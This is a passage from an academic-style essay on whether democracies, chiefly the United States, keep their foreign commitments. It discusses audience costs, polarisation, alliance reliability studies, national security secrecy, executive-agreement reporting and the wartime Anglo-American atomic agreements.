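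Statistical support for the idea that democracies make more effective threats has also weakened. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the dispute and crisis datasets used in most studies and found that they contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. Many of the apparent victories were not successful threats. Using a dataset of explicit demands backed by force, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other states'. Their objection also applies to Schultz's finding that targets resisted democratic challengers less often, because he used the same kind of dispute records.

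Two decades of surveys suggest that voters dislike leaders breaking promises, other things being equal. In real crises other things are seldom equal, and voters' views of the war, the economy or the president can outweigh that dislike.

### Polarisation

Audience costs depend on voters who might change their minds. In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), the political scientist Rachel Myrick argues that if nearly all of a president's party approves of whatever he does and nearly all of the other party disapproves, he has nothing to gain by keeping a promise or to lose by breaking one. She credits democracies with three traditional advantages (stable foreign policies, credible signals to adversaries and reliability as partners) and argues that extreme polarisation damages all of them. Voters stop holding their own leaders to account, and the opposition's objections carry no information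 because it objects to everything. Each new government also has an incentive to undo what the last one did.

Suppose 45 per cent of voters always approve of the president, 45 per cent never do, and 10 per cent judge him on his conduct. Even if a broken promise turned half of that last group against him, his approval would fall by only 5 points. If 60 per cent of voters judged him on his conduct, the same reaction would make it fall by 30.

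In a 2022 article, Myrick also examined how American polarisation affects the views of partners. She described the polarisation to some British respondents and not to others. Those who read about it were more pessimistic about relations with the United States, more consistently on long-term questions than on immediate ones. The long-term outlook matters to a partner deciding whether to give up something it cannot quickly rebuild.

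Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect*, have the best evidence that polarisation matters less than Myrick fears. During the transition after the 2016 election, they asked Americans to judge an empty threat by Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Democrats also accepted his excuse that backing down was in America's interest, even though they doubted his credibility. These results may not hold outside surveys, because respondents read a short scenario without hearing from party leaders or television hosts, and Trump had not yet taken any decisions in office. In a real breach, voters would hear that commentary and know the president's record.

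Polarisation may affect the credibility of promises more through changes of government than through approval ratings. When both parties agree on the main commitments abroad, as most Republicans and Democrats did in the early 1950s, an election poses little risk to a partner state. Once they disagree, any close election could end a commitment, whatever voters think about consistency.

### Do democracies keep their alliances?

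Researchers have compared states' promises with their later actions, mostly for military alliances. For many years the standard figure was Alan Sabrosky's 1980 finding that allies had fought beside one another in only about 27 per cent of wars. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell examined what each treaty required. Many did not oblige the ally to fight in that particular war, or only obliged it to stay neutral. Counting only the promises triggered by wars between 1816 and 1944, they found that states kept about three-quarters of them.

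A failure rate of 0.25 is above the 0.2 risk that the partner in the earlier example could tolerate. But that rate applies only if war comes. If the chance of war is 0.4, the overall risk is 0.1 and the partner can sign.

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds asked which states broke their promises over the same period. She reasoned that a state is likely to violate a treaty when its situation has changed since it signed, or when the violation would do it little harm. Her statistical tests supported both ideas. States whose power or domestic institutions had changed since signing were more likely to renege. Non-democracies were also more likely to renege, which she attributed to the weaker domestic consequences their leaders face, as were major powers, which have less need of a good reputation.

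These last two results have opposite implications for the United States, which should be more reliable because it is a democracy and less reliable because it is the strongest of the major powers. Her data can hardly show which matters more in its case, because the United States had almost no alliances between 1800 and the Second World War.

In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch analysed statistically whether states came to the aid of allies at war, and found that democracies did so less dependably than others. They argued that the people who gain from signing an alliance, such as officials, exporters and arms makers, are often different from those who bear the burden of honouring it, and that the second group has more say in a democracy once war is near. They also argued that majorities can shift even when no individual changes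 his mind.

Suppose three equal groups of voters are choosing between keeping an alliance, loosening it and leaving it. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers loosening, then leaving, then keeping. The third prefers leaving, then keeping, then loosening. Two of the three groups prefer keeping to loosening, two prefer loosening to leaving, and two prefer leaving to keeping, so a majority would rather replace whatever policy is in force. In practice, the outcome depends on who sets the agenda, which an election can change.

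Part of the disagreement with Leeds comes from the definition of a broken promise. An ally that stayed out of a war it had no obligation to join may look unreliable in a study of who joined which wars, but not in a study of treaty terms. Democracies draft treaties carefully because their legislatures worry about what they commit to, so a strict reading of the text favours them. But a partner may conclude that it can rely on the words of a democracy's treaty and should expect little beyond them.

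In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel tried to explain the instability by studying military alliances in effect between 1919 and 1989. A state was more likely to break off an alliance early when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than his predecessor, as when a labour party replaces a business party. The effect was much weaker in democracies, although their governments change hands more often. The researchers credit institutions that make sudden reversals difficult and voters who want agreements kept.

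Their result is the best statistical support for the democratic argument because it concerns a change of government, which is what a partner fears. But it averages over democracies of every size, and for more than forty years of the period studied the largest of them faced a common enemy. The data stop in 1989 and contain no American case comparable to Trump's two terms, which brought to power a coalition that differs from its predecessors on alliances themselves.

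### Signing what one already means to do

Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement commits members that accept it not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Members could delay accepting it for as long as they liked, and many did. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Beth Simmons (2000) followed 133 countries until 1997 and found that those that had accepted the commitment were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she controlled for their economic circumstances. Governments also complied more when their neighbours did. In related work the same year, she found that governments that respected the rule of law at home complied better, but that competitive elections alone did not have the same effect.

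Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the signatories were different to begin with. The IMF encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before they accepted the duty, so those that signed had already decided to comply. Suppose that some states would follow the rule 90 per cent of the time without a treaty, and others 30 per cent. If only the first group signs, signatories will comply three times as often as the rest, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. Once von Stein adjusted for such differences, the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

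Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal issue. They matched each signatory with a non-signatory that had looked equally likely to sign, and still found that signing changed behaviour. The exchange has not settled the size of the effect, but both sides agree that simply comparing signatories with non-signatories exaggerates it. Nyarko's comparison of treaties with executive agreements has the same problem.

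A treaty requirement that only screens, such as a two-thirds vote in the Senate, shows other countries that a government means well when it signs, but it does not protect them later. When Nixon stopped selling gold despite the IMF's gold rule, the other members negotiated new articles that made floating exchange rates lawful, rather than drive the United States out. The articles took effect in 1978. When the leading state breaks a rule, the others may have to change it instead of treating the breach as a compliance problem, as they would for a small country.

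### Autocrats have audiences too

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that the threat of domestic punishment, which may make democracies reliable, exists in most autocracies too. A dictator who depends on a ruling party or a group of generals can lose his job if they act together, and Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 partly because of his foreign adventures. For the threat to make a state reliable, the elite must be able to coordinate against the leader and must dislike backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that the elite could punish him. In Weeks's statistical analysis of military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions were chiefly regimes in which one man controls the party and the security services and can strike first at anyone who plots against him.

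In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's audience costs from its conduct in disputes, without using democracy as a stand-in. Higher costs made a country more willing to start a dispute, because its leaders expected their commitment to make the other side give way. A strong domestic audience can therefore make a state more assertive, so a weak partner that values restraint should not rely on that audience alone as a safeguard.

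Weeks's result also suggests a test for democracies. A president is safest from punishment when the people around him owe him their positions and his party's legislators fear his voters too much to act on their own judgement. Republican legislators who fell out with Trump over foreign policy have had reason to fear a primary challenge. The constitution still lets them act together against him, but they rarely do.

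### From ordinary democracies to a leading one

The alliance studies mostly ask whether a state helped its allies when war came. A weaker partner also has to worry that an ally will stay in the alliance but take advantage of it, and there is less evidence about this risk. *Ballots and Blackmail* used a dataset of military threats meant to make another state give something up, and found that pairs of democracies were significantly less likely than other pairs to coerce each other in this way. The finding held under several statistical methods. It gives democratic partners of a democratic leading state some reassurance about force, but it does not cover tariffs, sanctions or denied exports.

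Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a demand backed by force contains both a threat to punish refusal and an assurance not to punish compliance. They argue that a stronger state's threats are more believable but its assurances are less so, because nothing will stop it from making a new demand. They tested this by presenting Americans with an imaginary dispute with China, which put respondents in the position of the weaker party. As the theory predicts, making China stronger raised the credibility of its threats and lowered that of its assurances. A past record of restraint made the assurances more believable.

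On this view a leading state's main asset is its record, and one breach can damage its reputation with states that were not party to the original bargain. In 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, gave up his nuclear programme after seeking assurances that Washington would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States and its allies joined a war that ended in his death. Cebul and colleagues write that the United States arguably went back on its assurances. The intervention responded to an uprising that nobody had foreseen in 2003, and many Americans saw it as a humanitarian duty. North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been foolish to disarm.

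Realists think domestic institutions do little to explain American restraint. Schweller and others credit restraint towards Western Europe and Japan to the Soviet threat and shared interests, arguing that Washington treated its allies well because it needed them strong. One way to test this is to look at American conduct where the need was smaller. In the Charter of the Organization of American States, which the Senate approved, the United States promised not to intervene in its neighbours' affairs for any reason. In April 1965 Lyndon Johnson sent troops into the Dominican Republic, and their number soon passed 20,000. He said he was protecting American lives and preventing a communist takeover. The United States had the same legislature, courts, press and voters that stood behind its promises to Europe, and most Americans approved of the intervention.

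This counts against the idea that democratic institutions restrain a leading state wherever it acts. It fits better with Risse's claim that a sense of community among democracies produces the restraint, since Washington did not regard its Caribbean neighbours as equals in the way it did Britain. Ikenberry has conceded that American conduct in Latin America was often imperial. His theory covers relations among democracies with strong states, and he has two replies to the realists about those relations.

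One reply to the view that only fear of Moscow held the order together concerns timing. Forty-four governments agreed on the Bretton Woods institutions in July 1944, when the Soviet Union was an ally and sent a delegation. American officials designed that part of the order to prevent another depression, and the Cold War later strengthened it. The other reply is that the order outlasted the Soviet threat. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, realists expected the alliances to decay. Instead, NATO admitted new members that had asked to join, and governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995.

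Waltz saw NATO's survival as evidence that strong states keep institutions alive to serve their own purposes, which for the United States meant keeping a hold on European foreign policy. The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports him to some degree, because France and Germany opposed it openly and used every institutional channel they had but could not stop it. Yet the United States did not punish them in any lasting way, and no coalition formed against the United States.

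The best evidence for Ikenberry's argument comes from 1991 to 2016, when the Soviet threat had gone, American institutions had not changed, and the United States kept nearly all of its main commitments to its allies. Since 2017, the same institutions have coexisted with tariffs on allies and repeated withdrawals, which counts against his argument. Ikenberry himself wrote in 2017 that a hostile power bent on overturning the order had appeared, and that it sat in the Oval Office. The constitution was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the difference alone. The weakening of the agreement between the parties that once stood behind it may explain more.

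### What leaving costs

Even if voters do not care about broken promises, reputation still restrains a leading state, because other states may refuse to sign agreements with it after it breaks its word. Douglas Gibler, in *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), found that leaders who had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, cooperation declines between that state and the remaining members.

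Gibler attached reputations to leaders, and if partners blame the leader for a broken promise, an election can undo much of the damage to a democracy. When Joe Biden rejoined the Paris agreement in 2021, other members welcomed the United States back without conditions. This is good for American diplomacy but weakens the deterrent against leaving, because a president who wants to leave can expect a successor to repair the damage. However, partners that have seen the same country leave twice have more reason to blame the country.

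Counting new agreements can also mislead. After Trump withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, in January 2017, the other eleven went ahead without the United States and suspended about twenty provisions, most of which the Americans had wanted. American exporters lost the preferences the agreement would have given them in those markets. But Japan, which had championed the original agreement, signed a separate trade deal with the United States in 2019 under the threat of tariffs on its cars. A study that counted signatures would record continued cooperation. In the terms of the earlier model, Japan's estimate of the risk of betrayal had probably risen, and it signed because the value of refusing had fallen further.

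Reputational damage is easier to find in what partners do to protect themselves. In 2025 the European Union set up a €150 billion loan fund for buying weapons and required about two-thirds of the components, by value, to come from Europe or close partners such as Ukraine. Russia's war explains why Europeans wanted more weapons, but not why they limited how much of the money could go to American suppliers, whose factories were larger and whose equipment their armies already used.

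## How national security secrecy disables the checks

Executive-centred secrecy concentrates national security decisions, and the information needed to judge them, in the executive branch. It weakens legislators, judges, reporters and voters, because none of them can act until someone outside the executive knows what has happened. A president cannot hide a tariff from the importers who pay it, but he can hide the tapping of an ally's telephones, an arms shipment to that ally's rival, or a promise to a third country that conflicts with an earlier one. When he classifies such a decision, the Americans who might have objected learn of it late or never.

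### Powers granted in advance

Secrecy matters most when the president can act without anyone's consent, and Congress has authorized many such actions in advance. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency by signing a proclamation. The Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute in New York, has counted more than 120 statutory powers that a declaration makes available. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Trump did so twice in 2019 to keep his emergency on the Mexican border in place. The emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

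*Chadha* had the same effect on agreements with other countries. According to *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020), Congress had often authorised agreements on condition that one or both houses could reject the finished text. After the ruling, Congress amended many of these laws to remove the veto but kept the president's authority, and so lost its chance to read the agreements first.

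Congress can even lose track of what it has authorised. Its 2001 law permitting force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks names no country and sets no end date. Presidents applied it to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, and in 2013 the Pentagon refused to publish its list of those groups.

The legal tradition behind this generosity goes back to *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Prosecutors accused the Curtiss-Wright company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company replied that Congress had unlawfully delegated its legislative power to the president. The Supreme Court upheld the ban. Justice George Sutherland found that Congress may delegate broadly in foreign affairs, which was enough to decide the case. He also called the president the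 "sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations" and wrote that the president has confidential sources whose information may need to stay secret.

Government lawyers have quoted the phrase ever since. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, note that the phrase is now generally regarded as an overstatement. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that the president does not determine the whole of foreign policy alone. Sutherland's practical argument has held up better than his constitutional one, because the executive still has most of the information.

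The executive branch also decides who else may see secret information. Presidents set the classification rules by executive order, except for nuclear secrets, which Congress protected by statute. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced this authority to the president's role as commander in chief. A president can therefore release the parts of a secret file that help him and withhold the rest. In 2003, according to later court filings, George W. Bush authorised an aide to disclose parts of a classified estimate on Iraq to a reporter while the administration was answering a critic of the war.

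### Eight legislators

The law on covert action requires the president to inform the intelligence committees of both houses. In extraordinary circumstances, he may tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee. Cutting off money for such an operation would take 218 votes in a full House, but only four of its members would know about the operation.

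The Bush administration briefed a similarly small group on the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice-President Dick Cheney. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the wiretapping continued.

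The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. A member who did the same today could expect to lose access to later briefings, and the executive could cite the episode as a reason to tell Congress less. In June 2025 Jim Himes, one of the eight members of Congress briefed on the most sensitive intelligence, learned from social media that American aircraft had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. When an early assessment of the damage leaked days later, the administration said it would restrict the classified material it shared with Congress.

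A foreign partner that counts Congress as a veto point should ask how many members would know about a breach beforehand. If only eight members know and they may not tell their colleagues, they cannot assemble a majority, even if all eight object.

### Evidence that judges never see

Courts lose their power over secret decisions when the executive withholds the evidence or when a plaintiff cannot show that the government has harmed him.

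The first rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to produce its accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report and told judges not to insist on seeing a document, even in private, once the circumstances persuade them that disclosure would be dangerous. The report, which the Air Force declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

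The state-secrets privilege has also blocked a lawsuit in American courts by a citizen of an allied country. Macedonian police seized Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, at the end of 2003 after confusing him with a terrorism suspect. The CIA flew him to Afghanistan, held him for months and then left him on a road in Albania. American judges dismissed his suit because they found it could not proceed without revealing secrets about the agency's methods, although newspapers and European investigators had already described much of what happened. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2007. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights awarded him damages from Macedonia, but it had no jurisdiction over the United States.

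The second obstacle is standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. Only the government knew whose messages it had intercepted, and that information was classified. Four months later, Edward Snowden's leaks included an order for the phone records of millions of Verizon customers. This illegal disclosure gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the proof it needed to challenge the collection of those records, which an appeals court held unlawful in 2015.

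Judges sometimes reject the government's appeals to national security. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ordered the Pentagon to end its blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic, as reported in The Week's *Trump set back on voting, Kennedy Center, Anthropic*. The company had said that it did not want its technology used for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing, and the defence secretary had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Lin concluded from the officials' own words and actions that they meant to make an example of the company, and she rejected the "empty invocation of national security". Like El-Masri, Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, but it could point to the officials' statements, whereas his evidence was inside the CIA.

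### A promise that voters never heard

Secrecy also prevents audience costs, because the public can't punish a leader for breaking a promise it doesn't know about. In late 1972 South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, was resisting a peace agreement that would leave North Vietnamese troops on his territory. Nixon wrote to him privately that the United States would retaliate if the North broke the agreement, and in January 1973 he promised to respond with "full force". Thieu then dropped his opposition.

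Neither Congress nor the public knew of the promise Nixon had made in his letters to Thieu. Congress banned spending on further combat in Indochina in the summer of 1973, and Nixon resigned a year later. When North Vietnam attacked in 1975, Gerald Ford asked Congress for aid, but Congress did not give him what he asked for. One of Thieu's former ministers published the letters on the day Saigon fell. American voters were tired of the war and might not have punished Ford for breaking the promise even if they had known about it, but because it was secret, they never had to decide whether their country should keep its word. Thieu also could not judge the promise the way lenders in 1690s England judged the government's promise to repay them, because no legislature had backed it.

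Once a government classifies a routine subject, reporters depend on somebody to leak it. Few people are able to leak a private letter or a conversation between two leaders, and the recipient may be the only one with a reason to do so.

### Agreements missing from the record

It has been hard to establish how often the United States makes commitments that Congress and the public cannot see. A Senate subcommittee created in 1969 discovered military aid and base agreements that the executive had made without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 then required the State Department to send Congress every binding international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its taking effect. These executive agreements have made up well over nine-tenths of American international agreements since the late 1930s.

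Hathaway and colleagues sued the State Department for the memos that accompanied each unclassified agreement it reported. They obtained 5,689 memos, dating from January 1989 to January 2017, and checked them against the databases that an outsider could search. The government's own public database held 31 per cent of the reported agreements, while a commercial one, built largely by a law librarian, held 83 per cent. The text of 605 agreements appeared in no database, and the memos seem to have been the first public sign that nearly 300 of those agreements existed.

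The comparison also turned up agreements that Congress may never have received. The commercial database contained 2,027 for which the State Department produced no memo, including the 2014 agreement that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan. This number overstates how often the law was broken, since Kavass may have counted some political statements as agreements, and the US trade representative used a separate reporting process. Almost half of the agreements on finance, trade and investment lacked a memo.

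Fewer than half of the memos that did exist cited a source that clearly authorised the agreement, and almost a fifth cited nothing that supported it. The professors blame decades of neglect, secrecy and disorder in both branches and accuse no one of a scheme. Some State Department lawyers told them they trusted the commercial database more than the department's own.

All of this concerns unclassified agreements. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, estimated in 2017 that the United States was party to between 1,000 and 1,800 secret ones.

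Presidents have also moved commitments into nonbinding arrangements, which the 1972 act did not cover. The executive claims it can make these arrangements on practically any subject. The government kept no central collection of them, so Bradley and colleagues gathered more than 3,000, partly through requests to over twenty agencies. An official at the Federal Trade Commission described the legal review as an exchange of emails in which the State Department might ask the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

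According to the study, officials know what they give up by using nonbinding agreements. Several said that they chose binding agreements when they wanted the other side to take a commitment seriously. Vladimir Putin reasoned the same way when Bush first offered him a nonbinding arms reduction, and he insisted on a legal document. But 84 per cent of the joint statements in the study used "will", a word the State Department warns against because it sounds like an obligation. A partner that does not read closely could mistake a statement of intent for a promise.

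Their research helped persuade Congress to change the law in December 2022. Since 19 September 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress the text of new agreements each month, with a detailed account of the legal authority for each. It must do the same for nonbinding instruments that could have a significant effect on foreign policy, or that the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee requests in writing. The department must publish most of this material within 120 days of the agreement or instrument taking effect.

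The exceptions cover the subjects on which a partner has the most to lose. The department does not publish classified agreements, although an explanation in the Congressional Record (2022) says that Congress may receive classified information in an annex. Nonbinding instruments made under defence, armed forces or intelligence authorities are exempt from the duty altogether. This exclusion is large. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Police Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* reports that the Defense Department had identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to the professors' lawsuit.

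Compliance was uneven even under an administration that had negotiated the reform. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined the 311 agreements and instruments reported from October 2023 to March 2025 and found that the State Department had reported 90 of them late. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after it was concluded. The department published an estimated 86 per cent of the material it was required to publish, but met the deadline only 53 per cent of the time.

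The State Department gave the same legal justification for every nonbinding instrument, the president's general power over diplomacy. It could not be sure it had found them all, because it did not ask agencies to confirm that they had nothing more to report. Hollis (2026) points out in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that 88 of the 311 instruments were nonbinding, so the reform did bring a whole category of commitments into view.

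Since then the system has nearly stopped. The department stopped posting agreements in July 2025, during staff layoffs, and has resumed only in part. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson 2026) lists deportations to third countries, trade deals and Ukraine's natural resources among the subjects that the legal publication Lawfare had to work on without the documents. Lawfare sued in March 2026, and on 31 August Chief Judge James Boasberg rejected almost all of the government's motion to dismiss. Lawfare had a basis for suing that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked, because Congress had given the public a right to the text of the agreements.

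When Washington does not publish an agreement online, the partner usually still has its own copy, but it lacks defenders in Congress and cannot see what Washington has promised its neighbours. Timely reports to Congress would not fully solve this, because Congress would receive them after the president had already made the commitment.

Congress has stronger tools. It twice withheld money from agreements that the executive had reported late, though the Cato Institute notes that funding resumed as soon as Congress received the text. Mattler (2026), in *How Will Congress and the Public Learn the Details*, argues that Congress could compel disclosure of the terms of Trump's oil deal with Venezuela if the administration keeps them secret, though this would require a majority that wanted the information.

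### Officials who outlast elections

If secrecy keeps outsiders from influencing security policy, elections should do little to change it. Michael Glennon, a law professor and former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, makes this argument in *National Security and Double Government* (2015). He begins with Barack Obama, who campaigned against much of George W. Bush's security policy but as president kept military detention without trial, expanded drone strikes and continued mass surveillance.

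Glennon adapts his explanation from Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1867 that Britain had a dignified government for show and an efficient one that did the work. Glennon says that in the United States the presidency, Congress and the courts are the visible institutions, while a network of several hundred senior military, intelligence, diplomatic and police officials defines the threats, drafts the options and holds the secrets. He argues that elected leaders defer to this network because they lack its expertise and fear being blamed if they ignore a warning and an attack follows. He attributes the arrangement to ordinary incentives rather than a conspiracy.

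If the same officials run national security policy whoever wins an election, the alliance would survive a change of president, which a partner might at first find comforting. But those officials could also continue a harmful secret programme under a president who had promised to end it, and the partner could not rely on voters to stop it.

Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official under Bush, explained Obama's record differently in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that by 2009 judges, legislators, reporters and government lawyers had already forced Bush to modify his policies, so Obama inherited versions that had survived challenge. If he is right, the continuity between the two presidents' policies is evidence that the checks worked. His explanation fits detention at Guantánamo Bay, which had been challenged in court several times by then, but the other explanation fits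 the bulk collection of phone records, which reached open court only after Snowden's disclosures.

Trump's presidencies are a harder test of Glennon's argument. In December 2018 Trump ordered all American troops out of Syria against his officials' advice, and his defence secretary resigned. Hundreds of troops stayed, and James Jeffrey, Trump's envoy for Syria, later admitted that officials had played "shell games" to hide the true number from the president. This fits Glennon's account of the network well. But the network did not stop Trump from leaving the Iran agreement, and in his second term he has cut or replaced many of its staff. If career officials kept some American commitments steady, the president's power to remove them matters more to partners now than when Glennon wrote.

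### A second black box

Deeks extends the problem to AI in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Classification already makes national security decisions a black box to outsiders. AI adds a second, because even the people using a system may be unable to say why it recommended a target or flagged a person as a threat. She argues that together they make it harder to tell whether the government is acting lawfully and competently and can justify its actions.

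The usual remedy for secrecy is to give a few legislators or a judge security clearances and show them the file. With an opaque AI system, the file may not contain the reason for a decision. An official briefing the eight congressional leaders could describe the system and its error rate in testing, but could not explain the particular decision. If a mistake harmed a partner country's citizens, even an officer who wanted to give that country an honest explanation might be unable to.

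Deeks proposes a law, modelled partly on the covert-action rules, that would require high-level approval for the riskiest uses and notice to Congress. As with the covert-action rules, a president could limit briefings to a few members of Congress. She also looks to technology companies and allied governments as outside checks. Allies have more leverage where the United States needs their data, bases or troops, because they can ask for tests before taking part. Testing could also help investigators. If someone outside the agency has access to a system, they can run it on thousands of cases and count its errors, which they cannot do with a general's judgement.

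### Oversight after the event

Democracies must keep some of their security policy secret, and partners that share intelligence with them would want them to. Michael Colaresi, a political scientist, starts from this need for secrecy in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). Secrecy helps a leader protect the country, but citizens cannot tell whether he is using it for that purpose or to hide incompetence and abuse. If they suspect the latter, they will withhold the money and support he needs.

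Colaresi proposes oversight after the event. Legislative committees with real investigative powers, freedom of information laws that cover security agencies, and a free press let a government keep a secret while it matters and make exposure likely later. As in Pozen's argument about leaks, the prospect of exposure restrains leaders and reassures citizens. In Colaresi's comparisons of democracies, stronger oversight is associated with more success abroad. On his view, the United States could reassure its partners and still keep secrets.

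The argument holds when exposure is likely and comes while somebody can still punish the leader. Suppose a president would gain 5 from a secret breach and lose 20 if it came out while he was in office. Any chance of exposure above 25 per cent would deter him. If half of all exposures came after he had left office, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent.

American practice often fails this condition. The CIA began secretly detaining and torturing terrorism suspects in 2002. A Senate committee started a full investigation in 2009 and approved its report in 2012. It published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, nearly six years after Bush left office, following long arguments with the agency over what to black out. During the dispute, CIA officers searched computers that the committee was using. The full report, of more than 6,700 pages, is still secret. The executive controlled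 the timing because it controlled classification. Oversight in Colaresi's sense needs a legislature or an independent body that can release information over the executive's objection.

An inquiry after a breach may satisfy citizens, who can vote for someone else at the next election. But a partner that disarmed because it trusted a promise needs to know before the promise is broken, so later oversight helps it only as far as the prospect of that oversight deters a breach.

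### Reassurance in private

Keren Yarhi-Milo, also a political scientist, goes further and argues that secrecy can make a promise more believable. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) she asks why leaders reassure adversaries in private when public commitments are supposed to bind them. She answers that the other side could expose a secret concession and weaken the leader's support at home or among allies. Offering one therefore shows that the leader values the new relationship enough to take that risk.

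When Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, went secretly to Beijing in July 1971, he gave private assurances about Taiwan that would have enraged many Republicans. The Chinese could have published them, so Kissinger had given China a way to hurt the administration. Schelling described this kind of commitment, and it required no court or legislature.

Secret reassurance works only if the promise is unpopular at home, people would believe the recipient if it disclosed the promise, and disclosure would still hurt the leader who made it. The first condition limits its use for self-restraint, since a pledge to treat a small ally fairly would embarrass nobody. The last condition ties the assurance to one leader. Nixon told Chinese leaders that he would complete the opening of full relations in his second term, but he lost office first, and Carter completed it in 1979. Thieu could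 publish Nixon's letters in 1975, but Nixon was no longer president, so publication could not hurt him in office. Secret reassurance also harms others. The opening to China, for example, shocked Taiwan and Japan.

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that international organisations can enforce rules more easily if they can keep secrets. A state may know that another is breaking a rule but withhold its evidence for fear of exposing a spy or a satellite's capabilities. It will share more if the organisation can keep the evidence confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency began to use member states' intelligence more freely after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much it had missed in Iraq. In 1993 the United States showed the agency's governing board satellite pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea.

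A leading state has the best satellites, so it supplies most of the secret intelligence that international organisations receive and can choose which rule-breakers to expose. Confidentiality protects weaker partners only when the organisation's staff are able to test that intelligence and free to contradict the state that supplied it. The International Atomic Energy Agency did this in March 2003, when it told the UN Security Council that documents Washington had given it about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

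## Atomic cooperation with Britain and the transfer of European data

During the Second World War, Britain shared its atomic research with the United States in return for promises that only a few people in Washington knew about. Since 2000 the European Union has allowed companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States, relying on American assurances about privacy. Neither partner could see much of what American agencies did next. Britain lost the exchange of atomic information within three years and did not regain it for another twelve. European judges have twice ruled that the American assurances were too weak.

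### What Roosevelt promised

Britain started the first government project to design an atomic bomb, and in 1941 its scientists helped persuade American officials that such a weapon was feasible. The American project soon outgrew the British one, and by early 1943 its managers were withholding most of their results from the British. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and the two signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943.

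The preamble in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) explains that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Britain therefore sent scientists to North America and put off building its own plants. The British and American governments promised never to use the bomb against each other. They also promised not to use it against anyone else, or share information about it with others, without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would supervise the exchange of information. Churchill let the president decide what share of any postwar industrial benefits would be fair and just for Britain.

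The agreement served a wartime purpose, but Britain wanted the partnership to continue after the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, he and Churchill approved a memorandum that continued full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt told almost none of his advisers. When British officials raised the memorandum in June 1945, two months after his death, the Americans could not find their copy, and the British sent a photocopy. The original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because a clerk had assumed that "tube alloys", the code name for the bomb project, had something to do with ships.

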